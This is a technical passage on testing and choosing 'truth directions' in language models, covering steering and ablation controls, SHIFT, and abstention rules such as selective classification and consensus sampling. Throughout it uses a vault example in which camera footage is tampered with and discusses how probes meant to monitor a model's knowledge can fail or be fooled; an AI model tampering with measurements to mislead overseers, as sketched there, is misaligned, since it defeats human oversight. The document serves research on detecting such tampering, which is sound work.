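Any large enough push can disrupt a model, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with several random directions of the same length, with a direction trained on shuffled labels, and with the opposite sign. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) ran such controls on 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, had refused to answer. Random pushes about 0.3 times as long as the activation left at least 29 of the refusals in place. When the pushes were 1.2 times as long as the activation, one of three random directions turned 16 of the refusals into wrong answers.

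Removing a direction d tests whether the model's output depends on it. The researcher replaces the activation h with h − (h·d)d, as in recursive CCS, but then runs the model's remaining layers instead of training another probe.

A random direction is a weak control for removal because it usually captures little of the difference between inputs. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model 30 pairs of questions that differed only in which of two things was the cause, and measured how much its predictions differed within each pair. Removing one direction shrank this difference by 96.3%, while removing a random direction left it almost unchanged (+0.7%). But they had chosen the first direction because it captured most of the difference between such pairs, so a random one was very unlikely to have as large an effect. Removing a direction found in the same way,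 but using nonsense questions, shrank the difference by 31.7%. A method that erases everything a linear probe could use to read the label shrank it by only 21.6%. Much of the 96.3% reduction may therefore come from differences other than the answer.

Swapping takes the candidate's value from one input and puts it into another:

h_A + (h_B·d − h_A·d)d.

Suppose the activation's value along d is 5 on "Paris is in France" and −3 on "Paris is in Spain". Swapping in the second value subtracts 8d from the first activation and leaves the rest unchanged. The advantage over adding a direction is that the model really produces the new value. As controls, the researcher can swap in a value from another true statement, which should change little, and swap values along random directions. Patching instead copies the whole activation from one input to the other.

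Ding and Zhang tried both on questions whose stated facts contradict common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Setting the one value to its average on ordinary questions moved accuracy from 50% to 51%, although with 80 questions the test could have missed a change of several points. They then took 42 questions that the model had got wrong and changed the activations in its last block:

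| Change to the activation | Errors corrected, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Replace it with itself | 0 |
| Add one average direction | 8 |
| Copy it from a random other question | 13 |
| Copy it from a matching question the model got right | 24 |

The average direction came from the differences between the 42 questions and the matching ones. It corrected 8 errors, which is weak evidence of success because copying from a random question corrected more. The 24 corrections from copying are also weak evidence, because the activation at the final position after the last block alone determines the next word. Copying that activation should therefore copy the other question's answer, whether or not it contains information about truth.

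### Interventions on truth directions

The test for truth directions goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). They trained probes on one kind of statement, such as claims about cities, then shifted a model's activations along each probe's direction while the model judged claims about Spanish words. They scored each shift from 0, for no effect, to about 1, for making the model treat false statements as it normally treats true ones. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, shifting along the difference between the average activations of true and false statements scored 0.85. An ordinary supervised probe trained on the same statements scored 0.33, and CCS 0.31.

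They also tested a control direction that separates likely from unlikely text, regardless of truth. It scored 0.70 when they computed it as a difference of averages. It did less well at making true statements look false (0.54, against 0.97 for the truth direction). A candidate can therefore beat random directions just because it tracks how probable a text is. A careful test should also compare the candidate with directions for other properties, such as probability, topic and agreement with the user.

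*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* describes a way to remove effects that a push has on all words alike. The model reads an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in". The researchers push the last activation towards "true" and, separately, towards "false". Each time, they record the change in log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. The effect specific to truth is a difference in differences:

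β = (correct⁺ − correct⁻) − (random⁺ − random⁻).

Suppose the positive push changes the two log-probabilities by 0.6 and 0.2, and the negative push changes them by −0.3 and 0.1. Then β = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the push had raised the log-probability of every ending equally, β would be 0.

The researchers divided β by the spread in their data that this calculation left unexplained, and averaged the absolute values of the results over 48 combinations of model and dataset. Their own three-way probe scored 0.439. A probe that separates truth from whether a statement contains a negation scored 0.411, although it classified statements less well and transferred poorly to other subjects. The difference of averages scored only 0.155, which is surprising given its success in the earlier study. The two studies used different models and intervened at different points in the text, so a ranking of candidates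 from one kind of intervention may not hold for another. The score also omits the sign of β, which a researcher choosing a candidate should keep because it shows whether a push towards "true" helps or harms the correct answer.

### General and specific truth directions

A direction can track truth across many kinds of statements and still have little useful effect on answers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that models contain truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work for all kinds of truth to those that work for only one. Their data covered definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction, ethics and several kinds of lying.

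To find the general directions, they trained a probe on all the kinds together, removed its direction, and repeated this on what was left. They then removed the general directions and trained probes on one kind at a time to find the specific directions. The first general direction was at least 85% accurate on every kind. Most of the specific directions worked well on their own kind but were close to chance on the others.

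The study tested the effects on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 factual questions, comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Adding a specific direction raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5% (an average change of 0.05 in the log ratio), and adding the general direction lowered them by about 7% (a change of −0.07). The changes were smallest where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer, so the interventions mostly altered its confidence and rarely its choice. The study seems to have included no random directions of equal size for comparison, which makes such small effects hard to interpret.

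Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes. The test questions were also all factual, whereas the general direction partly reflects whether the model is giving in to a user's opinion. Either way, a researcher who chose the candidate that most improved factual answers would discard the general direction and keep one that might fail on other subjects.

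Their results also suggest repeating the test whenever developers train the model further. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth were poor at detecting when a chat model had changed its answer to please a user. On a 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after it, where guessing gives 0.5.

### A direction that predicts correctness without producing it

Kazei looked for a direction that would make a small model's answers correct. A probe in a middle layer of Qwen3-1.7B predicted whether the model was about to answer a question correctly, and Kazei pushed the activations along the probe's direction. The largest positive push corrected 17% of 30 questions the model had got wrong, and the largest negative push also corrected 17%. Across six pushes, only ten of the questions ever became correct, and five of them accounted for most of the changes. In many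 of these cases, the model had nearly given the right answer without a push.

This is good evidence against that direction, but weaker evidence against truth directions in general. The probe predicted whether the model's own next answer would be correct, not whether a statement in the text is true. It was also only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used the question's text and category, so it may have contained little knowledge. Pushing the model along a direction also can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

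The same method did work for refusals. A push slightly shorter than the activation raised the share of wrong answers that opened with typical refusal wording, such as "As of 2024", from 10% to 97%, but only 30% were actual refusals. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing its activations, produced refusals 37% of the time. The direction seems to have controlled the first word, and the rest of the answer followed from that word.

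### Why an effect on answers can select the wrong candidate

All these experiments measure the model's output. This makes them seriously flawed for choosing between the model-belief and human-belief features, because a model trained to imitate people may well use the human-belief feature to decide what to write. Suppose a model represents a popular medical claim as false but is continuing a text by someone who believes it. Pushing the human-belief feature from "true" to "false" would change the continuation, while pushing the model-belief feature might change nothing. The test would then favour the human-belief feature because the model is good at imitation.

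The questions about fictional worlds give a milder example. Probes recovered the answer that followed from the stated facts at least 97% of the time, while the models' own answers were right only about half the time and often followed common sense instead. Changing the probed value had no detectable effect on those answers, so a researcher who required such an effect would have rejected the feature even though it was more accurate than the answers. The comparison is imperfect because Ding and Zhang found that their probes often transferred poorly to reworded questions, and because a model can follow the rules of a story without believing them.

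Comparing the sizes of the effects creates a related bias. In Kazei's experiment on refusals, two probes separated refusals from wrong answers almost equally well (88.9% and 89.4% accuracy). But with equal pushes, one changed the first word to a refusal opening in 41% of cases and the other in 92%. A direction that Kazei had optimised to produce such openings needed the smallest push. The most effective candidate may simply be the one closest to the words the researcher counts, which in a test for truth could be a feature for saying "Yes".

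### Measuring consequences and success

A better test is to change a candidate and then measure predictions that depend on the facts but not on anyone's opinion of them. In the vault example, suppose a thief has taken the diamond and left a convincing picture in front of the camera. The researcher asks the model to predict what a guard watching the video will report and whether a robot arm closing over the pedestal will grip anything.

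Changing the human-belief feature from "present" to "absent" should change the model's prediction of the guard's report but not of the arm's grip. Changing the model-belief feature from "absent" to "present" should make the model predict that the arm will grip something. It may also change the predicted report, if the model partly infers the guard's belief from what is really there. The prediction about the arm is therefore the more useful test.

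The researcher could run the test as follows.

1. Choose situations in which the candidates disagree about a fact, and in which that fact has several physical or computational consequences.
2. Check that the model predicts those consequences correctly when nobody intervenes.
3. Swap each candidate's value with its value from a matching situation in which the fact is different. Do the same with random directions and with directions for text probability and for saying "Yes".
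4. Measure the change in the predicted consequences, and subtract the change in predictions that the fact should not affect.
5. Separately, measure the change in what the model expects people to say.

The test should use consequences that the prompt doesn't state and that don't reword the original claim. Otherwise the push may change the prediction just by making one word more likely.

Success at a task is harder to fake. Suppose a function is documented as sorting numbers from smallest to largest, but a bug reverses the order. The model has to write code that uses the function, and an automated test checks whether the code works. A feature that tracks what readers of the documentation believe would represent the function as working as described, but the model may have detected the bug. If it has, removing the model-belief feature should make the model's code fail more often.

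Suppose the model's code passes its tests on 80% of 200 tasks normally, 60% with candidate A removed, 78% with candidate B removed and 79% with a control direction removed. The gap between A and B is 18 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so the model seems to rely more on A. Whether the code passes doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the function.

No study seems to have compared a model-belief candidate with a human-belief candidate in this way, and the comparison could fail. For example, a model might store the same information in more than one place, so removing a single direction could have no effect even if the model uses the feature. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports that intervening on several directions together can reliably flip answers to factual statements while preserving unrelated behaviour, so a researcher may need to change more than one direction at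 once.

A model trained on human text may also predict what people would *write* about a consequence. If people would be wrong about the consequence too, the prediction would follow the human-belief feature, so it's best to use consequences that instruments or computers record. The test is much weaker against the strongest human-belief feature, because well-informed people with good tools would also find the bug.

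### Classifiers that behave identically

Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, has posed a simplified version of the problem. Two classifiers give the same answer on every input in some set, but only one does so for the intended reason. The researcher must work out which will be more accurate on a wider set, without labels for any inputs on which they differ. In the hard version, the researcher cannot see those inputs at all, while the relaxed version provides them unlabeled. Researchers using the two-stage procedure usually face the relaxed version, because they can find inputs on which the candidates disagree without labels.

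Marks and his coauthors developed a method called SHIFT for a simple case of the hard version. They trained a classifier meant to identify profession on short biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On biographies where profession and gender varied independently, its answers matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62%.

SHIFT looks for the reason inside the model:

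1. Train sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once.
2. Use interventions, or quick approximations to them, to find the features that most affect the classifier's answers. In this case there were 67.
3. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it belongs to the task. Here, 55 of the features concerned gender.
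4. Switch off the features that don't belong.

Accuracy on profession rose to 89%, then to 93% after the researchers retrained the classifier's last layer on the original, ambiguous biographies. A classifier trained on biographies in which profession and gender varied independently also reached 93%.

A commenter questioned whether this solved the hard version, because the researchers had built and described the features using the Pile. That large collection of text presumably includes male nurses and female professors, so the descriptions drew on examples where the two classifiers would differ. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would probably have been enough, because a person can see from biographies of female nurses when a feature responds only to female pronouns. Such a feature might respond to those pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but he thought this far-fetched.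 He accepted that ruling out such alternatives could be harder with larger models and subtler behaviour.

For truth, the alternative is plausible. On questions that people can settle, the same statements activate a feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans", so a person reading those examples could give both features the same description. Marks expected the third step to fail completely here, because choosing between the two features would be as hard as choosing between the two classifiers. The relaxed version helps only a little, because the researcher can see the statements on which the features differ but doesn't know which of those statements are true.

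Marks suggested describing features by how they interact with other features instead of by the texts that activate them. He thought this was most promising for measurement tampering, where a classifier that relies on the measurements has to depend on features about cameras, while the intended classifier may not. For truth candidates, a researcher could swap the features that represent what the camera shows between two situations and see which candidate's value changes. The human-belief feature should change. The model-belief feature should change much less if the model has other evidence about the diamond, but both should change if the camera is the model's only evidence.

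### Whether the difference can always be found

All these methods assume that something inside the model distinguishes the two reasons for an answer. Christiano questions this assumption in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* His best example is the test for prime numbers that 294,409 passes without being prime. A prime passes because it has no smaller factors to interfere, whereas 294,409 passes through a series of coincidences. Subtracting 1 from each of its three prime factors gives 36, 72 and 108, which all happen to divide 294,408.

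If a model contained this test and no better one, it would do the same calculation in both cases, and its activations would not need to record which explanation applied. Similarly, a model might predict a reassuring video both when the diamond is safe and when someone has tampered with the camera, without representing the difference in any form that a person or program could find efficiently. Interventions and SHIFT would then fail for the same reason as probes, and the right feature would not be on the two-stage procedure's list.

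Better tests for prime numbers exist, and Christiano knew of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that nobody can distinguish efficiently. But people took a long time to find the better tests, and he saw no obvious way to derive them automatically from the simpler test. He gave perhaps a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

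He also thought it would be very strange for a capable model to understand a room in this way. A physical scene has many connected parts, while the primality of a number is more like an isolated fact. One of his suggestions is to monitor how hard it is for a model to answer questions about what is happening, so that people notice if it starts to get harder. A researcher could do something similar by staging increasingly subtle thefts and training a supervised probe on the known outcomes. If the probe starts to fail while the model still predicts the video correctly, the model may no longer represent the difference in a form the probe can read, in which case no choice among the candidates would be safe.

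## Keeping all surviving candidates and abstaining when they disagree

A researcher who can't safely choose one candidate can keep all the surviving candidates. The procedure then answers a question only when they all give the same answer. Otherwise it abstains or passes the question to a person for review.

If the right candidate is among the survivors, every answer they all agree on is also the right candidate's answer, and the researcher doesn't need to know which candidate that is. This makes the rule attractive for the model-belief and human-belief features, which labels from people can't separate. If one feature gives "present" for the diamond in the vault and the other gives "absent", the procedure abstains and someone checks the vault.

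The guarantee no longer holds if the search never returned the right candidate or a wrong label removed it, even though the survivors may still agree on most questions. The researcher also has to fix every candidate's sign beforehand, because a candidate and its reverse disagree on every question, and a list containing both would never produce an answer.

### Selective classification

For a classifier that may abstain, coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is its error rate on those questions. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the case where the risk must be zero. Their strategy keeps every hypothesis that matches all the labels and abstains on any question where two of these hypotheses disagree. They proved that no strategy that guarantees zero risk has higher coverage.

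The analysis assumes that the labels contain no errors and that one candidate is always right. If the list of candidates is finite and the labelled questions resemble the later ones, the share of abstentions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of labels. But the upper limit on this share grows in proportion to the number of candidates, because each survivor may differ from the right candidate on different questions, and the abstentions add up. The number of labels needed to choose one candidate grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With eight candidates and 102 random labels, each survivor probably differs from the right one on at most 5% of questions, so the procedure could abstain on up to 7 × 5% = 35%. By the same reasoning, lowering that limit to 5% takes 711 labels.

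An infinite list of candidates can be far worse. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a distribution of questions on which any strategy with zero risk must abstain every time. They prove a guarantee for data from a mixture of Gaussians, but it depends on a quantity that can grow like (log m)^d, where d is the number of dimensions. That guarantee is worthless with thousands of dimensions. The rule therefore needs a short list from the search and can't use every linear probe that fits the labels.

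No candidate is likely to be perfect. El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* drops the assumption that one is, and shows that, under a technical condition, a learner that may abstain can do as well as the best hypothesis in its class on the questions it answers. But that hypothesis may itself be wrong quite often. If the best candidate is wrong on 5% of all questions and the procedure answers 70% of them, up to 5/70, or about 7%, of its answers could be wrong.

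### A rule for flagging bad inputs

A commenter on Burns's 2022 post, the one who had constructed the example with eight features from three facts, proposed a related rule that doesn't require a list of candidates. It tests whether an input x is bad, where x might be a plan for running the vault:

is_it_bad(x) = the highest consistency of any predictor that separates x from obviously good inputs

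To compute this, a researcher trains a probe to be consistent, as in CCS, but requires its answer on x to differ from its answer on the good inputs. If the best such probe is still highly consistent, the researcher flags x. Training maximizes consistency directly, so the researcher doesn't have to enumerate the features. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a similar shortcut for linear classifiers. They add a new example to the training data as a positive, then as a negative, and abstain if a linear classifier can fit the data both times.

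The rule flags every bad input x if four assumptions hold: the model represents x as bad, the probe can read this representation, training gets close to the maximum consistency, and the flagging threshold is below the model-belief feature's consistency. The model-belief feature then separates x from the good inputs, so the maximum is at least as high as that feature's consistency, no matter how many other features classify x as good.

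The price is false alarms, because a single coherent and prominent feature that wrongly rejects x is enough to flag it. Suppose a plan briefly covers the camera in order to repair it. The model may know that the diamond is safe, but people watching the video would not, so the human-belief feature would trigger the flag. The commenter thought such false alarms might be acceptable in many applications, and that a system could perhaps choose plans fairly safely by maximising

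outcome(x) − large constant × is_it_bad(x).

Such a system would give up every good plan that people would mistake for a bad one. If the system understands more than people do, those plans could be some of its most useful.

If consistency is the only requirement, this rule avoids misses by flagging nearly everything. In the commenter's example with three facts, suppose the first two are the obviously good inputs. The direction (1, 1, −1) accepts both, rejects the third and has the same loss as (1, 1, 1), so the rule flags the third fact whether or not it is true. The commenter recognised that the search would need to exclude uninteresting predictors by their salience or simplicity without excluding the truth. A stricter requirement reduces false alarms but makes the model-belief feature more likely to be excluded, and then the rule can miss something.

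### Learning from each abstention

Abstentions become less frequent if each one leads to a trusted label. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learning in which the learner may answer "I don't know" and then observes the true answer. Its other answers must be accurate, except for a small allowed chance of failure, and it may answer "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

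One of their algorithms, for a finite list of hypotheses and error-free observations, is the unanimity rule with elimination. Whenever two remaining hypotheses disagree, it abstains, observes the answer and removes every hypothesis that was wrong. A list of eight therefore leads to at most seven abstentions. This limit holds even if an adversary picks the questions, a case that selective classification doesn't allow. That is valuable in the vault, where an AI system is searching for plans and the questions may be unlike any earlier ones.

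They also give an example of how guessing instead of abstaining can go wrong. An agent repeatedly crosses a network by one of three paths and observes the cost of each step it takes. It starts with the middle path, which costs 13, and fits a simple formula to the costs it has observed. The formula predicts a cost of 14 for each of the other two paths, so the agent takes the middle path forever, although one of the others costs only 12. A researcher who commits to the human-belief feature could get stuck in the same way, whereas abstentions would show which questions to investigate.

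The limit of seven depends on observing the true answer every time. If nobody can find out whether the diamond is still there, no candidate can be ruled out, and the procedure will keep abstaining on similar questions indefinitely. Observations can also be wrong, and Li and colleagues left open whether there is a general way to adapt such algorithms to handle errors.

### Bounds over the plausible hypotheses

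*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to probabilities of harm. It describes an imaginary committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that member, but the highest probability of harm given by any member is at least as high as the correct member's. An action is therefore acceptable only if the most pessimistic member considers it safe enough.

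Real theories are not equally plausible, so the researchers rank them by posterior probability, which is their probability given the evidence so far. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true probability of harm at every step, even if the observations are not independent.

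This gives a principled way to decide when to drop a truth candidate. With eight equally likely candidates and a 5% risk of losing the right one, the probability cutoff α has to be below 0.05/8, or about 0.6%. If labels are wrong at random 5% of the time and the rivals match every label, a candidate that contradicts one label is 1/19 as probable as each rival and stays in the set. A second contradiction lowers that ratio to 1/361, and the candidate is dropped. If the label errors follow human misconceptions instead, the calculation no longer limits the risk of dropping the feature that tracks the model's beliefs.

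Bengio and colleagues discuss a very similar pair of rival theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when someone records harm as having occurred. The evidence can't distinguish them while the records are accurate, so a small enough α will probably keep both. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the correct theory, a system that heeds both theories could avoid the first instance of tampering. But once a false record enters the evidence, the correct theory loses probability, perhaps dramatically, so a researcher should set up the rule before tampering begins.

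Their experiment shows how cautious the rule can become. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion. With α close to 0, the rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories. The researchers list excessive caution among the unsolved problems.

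### Consensus sampling

Unanimity lets one bad candidate block every answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, allow some candidates to be bad. They consider k models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives this output.
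3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If it is not accepted, try again. Abstain after R failed rounds.

The algorithm's chance of producing an unsafe output is provably at most R times the average for the s safest models, and this holds without anyone defining "unsafe" in advance. The guarantee about abstention also requires that a majority of the models are safe and that the safe ones give similar outputs. For example, if two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 20%, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R.

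For truth candidates, the outputs are "Yes" and "No". Suppose three candidates give "Yes" probabilities of 90%, 80% and 10%, and the researcher trusts that two of the three are sound (s = 2). In one round, the algorithm returns each answer with a probability equal to the average of its two lowest values, which is 45% for "Yes" and 15% for "No". It abstains the remaining 40% of the time. Allowing three rounds reduces abstentions to 6% but raises the chance of returning "No" to 23%. With s = 1 and candidates that are always certain, the algorithm becomes the unanimity rule.

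Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. Separately trained language models may overlap very little when they write long texts. Low overlap is less of a problem for yes-or-no answers, but the method also needs most candidates to be sound, which is a strong assumption when several may follow human belief rather than the truth.

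*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that tosses a coin after the last failed round and returns one of the rejected outputs, instead of abstaining, if the coin lands one way. This makes the system more useful, but with truth candidates, the extra answers would be to questions on which the candidates disagree.

### How many questions get an answer

Suppose there are k candidates, and each of the others differs from the right one on a share d of the questions, independently of the rest. All k candidates then agree on a share (1 − d)^(k − 1) of the questions.

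| Candidates | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 8 | 93% | 70% | 21% |
| 20 | 83% | 38% | 1% |

So adding candidates to make sure that the right one is on the list can be expensive.

Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent, because candidates tend to go wrong on the same difficult questions and some are near-copies of one another. This overlap raises coverage. If all seven rivals differ from the right candidate on the same 5% of questions, coverage is 95% instead of the 70% expected under independence, and it stays at 95% with 20 candidates. If each rival instead differs on a separate 5%, coverage is 65% with eight candidates and 5% with 20. In Kuboyama's comparisons of ordinary classifiers, the unanimity rule would have answered about 79% of the examples. A researcher can measure coverage for truth candidates without labels.

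### Choosing by the cost of an error

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes two ways to balance errors against abstentions. The first assigns a penalty to each, and the second maximizes coverage while keeping the risk below a target. Under the first approach, suppose the penalty is 1 for abstaining and C for a wrong answer. If the favoured answer to a disputed question is right with probability p, the expected penalty for answering is (1 − p)C, so abstaining is better when C is greater than 1/(1 − p). That threshold is 2 when p is 50%, 10 when it is 90% and 100 when it is 99%.

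The best rule also depends on how the candidates' mistakes are related. The results below are for 10,000 questions and eight candidates. In the first column, one candidate is always right and the other seven are each wrong on 5% of questions, independently. In the second, three candidates follow what the model believes and five follow what humans believe. The two groups differ on 500 questions, and the model is right about all of them.

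| Rule | Independent mistakes | Shared human belief |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only if all agree | 3,017 abstentions, no errors | 500 abstentions, no errors |
| Majority vote | about 1 error | 500 errors |
| One candidate, with a 90% chance of having chosen a right one | 50 errors on average | 50 errors on average |

Majority vote is clearly best if the mistakes are independent, unless an error is about 3,000 times as bad as an abstention. If most candidates share the human misconceptions, majority vote is the worst of the three methods, and choosing one candidate beats abstaining only if an error is less than ten times as bad as an abstention. The average of 50 errors for choosing one candidate is also misleading, because it comes from a 10% chance of 500 errors and a 90% chance of none. Weighted ensembles of probes have the same weakness as majority vote when most of the weight follows one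 view.

For a trivia service, an occasional wrong answer may be less of a problem than sending hundreds of questions to reviewers, so it makes sense to choose a candidate. Abstaining is safer for a system that guards something valuable, because an AI searching for plans could exploit a wrong choice.

### Why the hard questions go unanswered

Coverage can be high overall but very low on the questions that matter. Suppose 20% of questions are hard, and each of seven rivals differs from the right candidate on a quarter of those, independently, but on none of the easy ones, so each rival differs on 5% of all questions. Overall coverage is 83%, but all the candidates agree on only 0.75⁷, or 13%, of the hard questions. With 20 candidates, overall coverage is still 80%, but coverage of the hard questions falls to 0.4%.

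The earlier steps of the procedure make this pattern worse. Labels eliminate the candidates that go wrong on questions people can check, so the survivors agree on those. They still disagree mostly on questions nobody could label, which are the ones the researcher wanted the method to answer.

If the human-belief feature survives, the rule gives only answers that this feature also gives, so it can never give an answer that well-informed people would deny. It can still save people work, since reaching the well-informed view might take months of research. An abstention can also be informative, because it may mark a question on which the model has the right answer and well-informed people don't.

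When the surviving candidates disagree on a question, sending it to human reviewers helps only if the reviewers have independent evidence, such as a new measurement, a proof or a visit to the vault.

A researcher could get answers to some of the hard questions, instead of abstaining, by ignoring any candidate that gives a probability near 50%. On a question about which people have no opinion, the researcher would then ignore the human-belief feature and could use the model-belief feature's answer. This weakens the guarantee, because the right candidate now has to give a confident answer as well as be on the list. If the model is unsure and another candidate gives a confident answer, the researcher would accept that answer even if it is wrong.

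The surviving candidates may all make the same mistake, so their agreement needs checking too. The researcher can check it as they would validate a single candidate, using about 60 trusted labels on randomly chosen questions where the survivors all agree. But the result applies only to the kinds of question that the labels cover. On hard questions without labels, the survivors could agree on a wrong answer because none of them is the model-belief feature, and the procedure would give that answer instead of abstaining.
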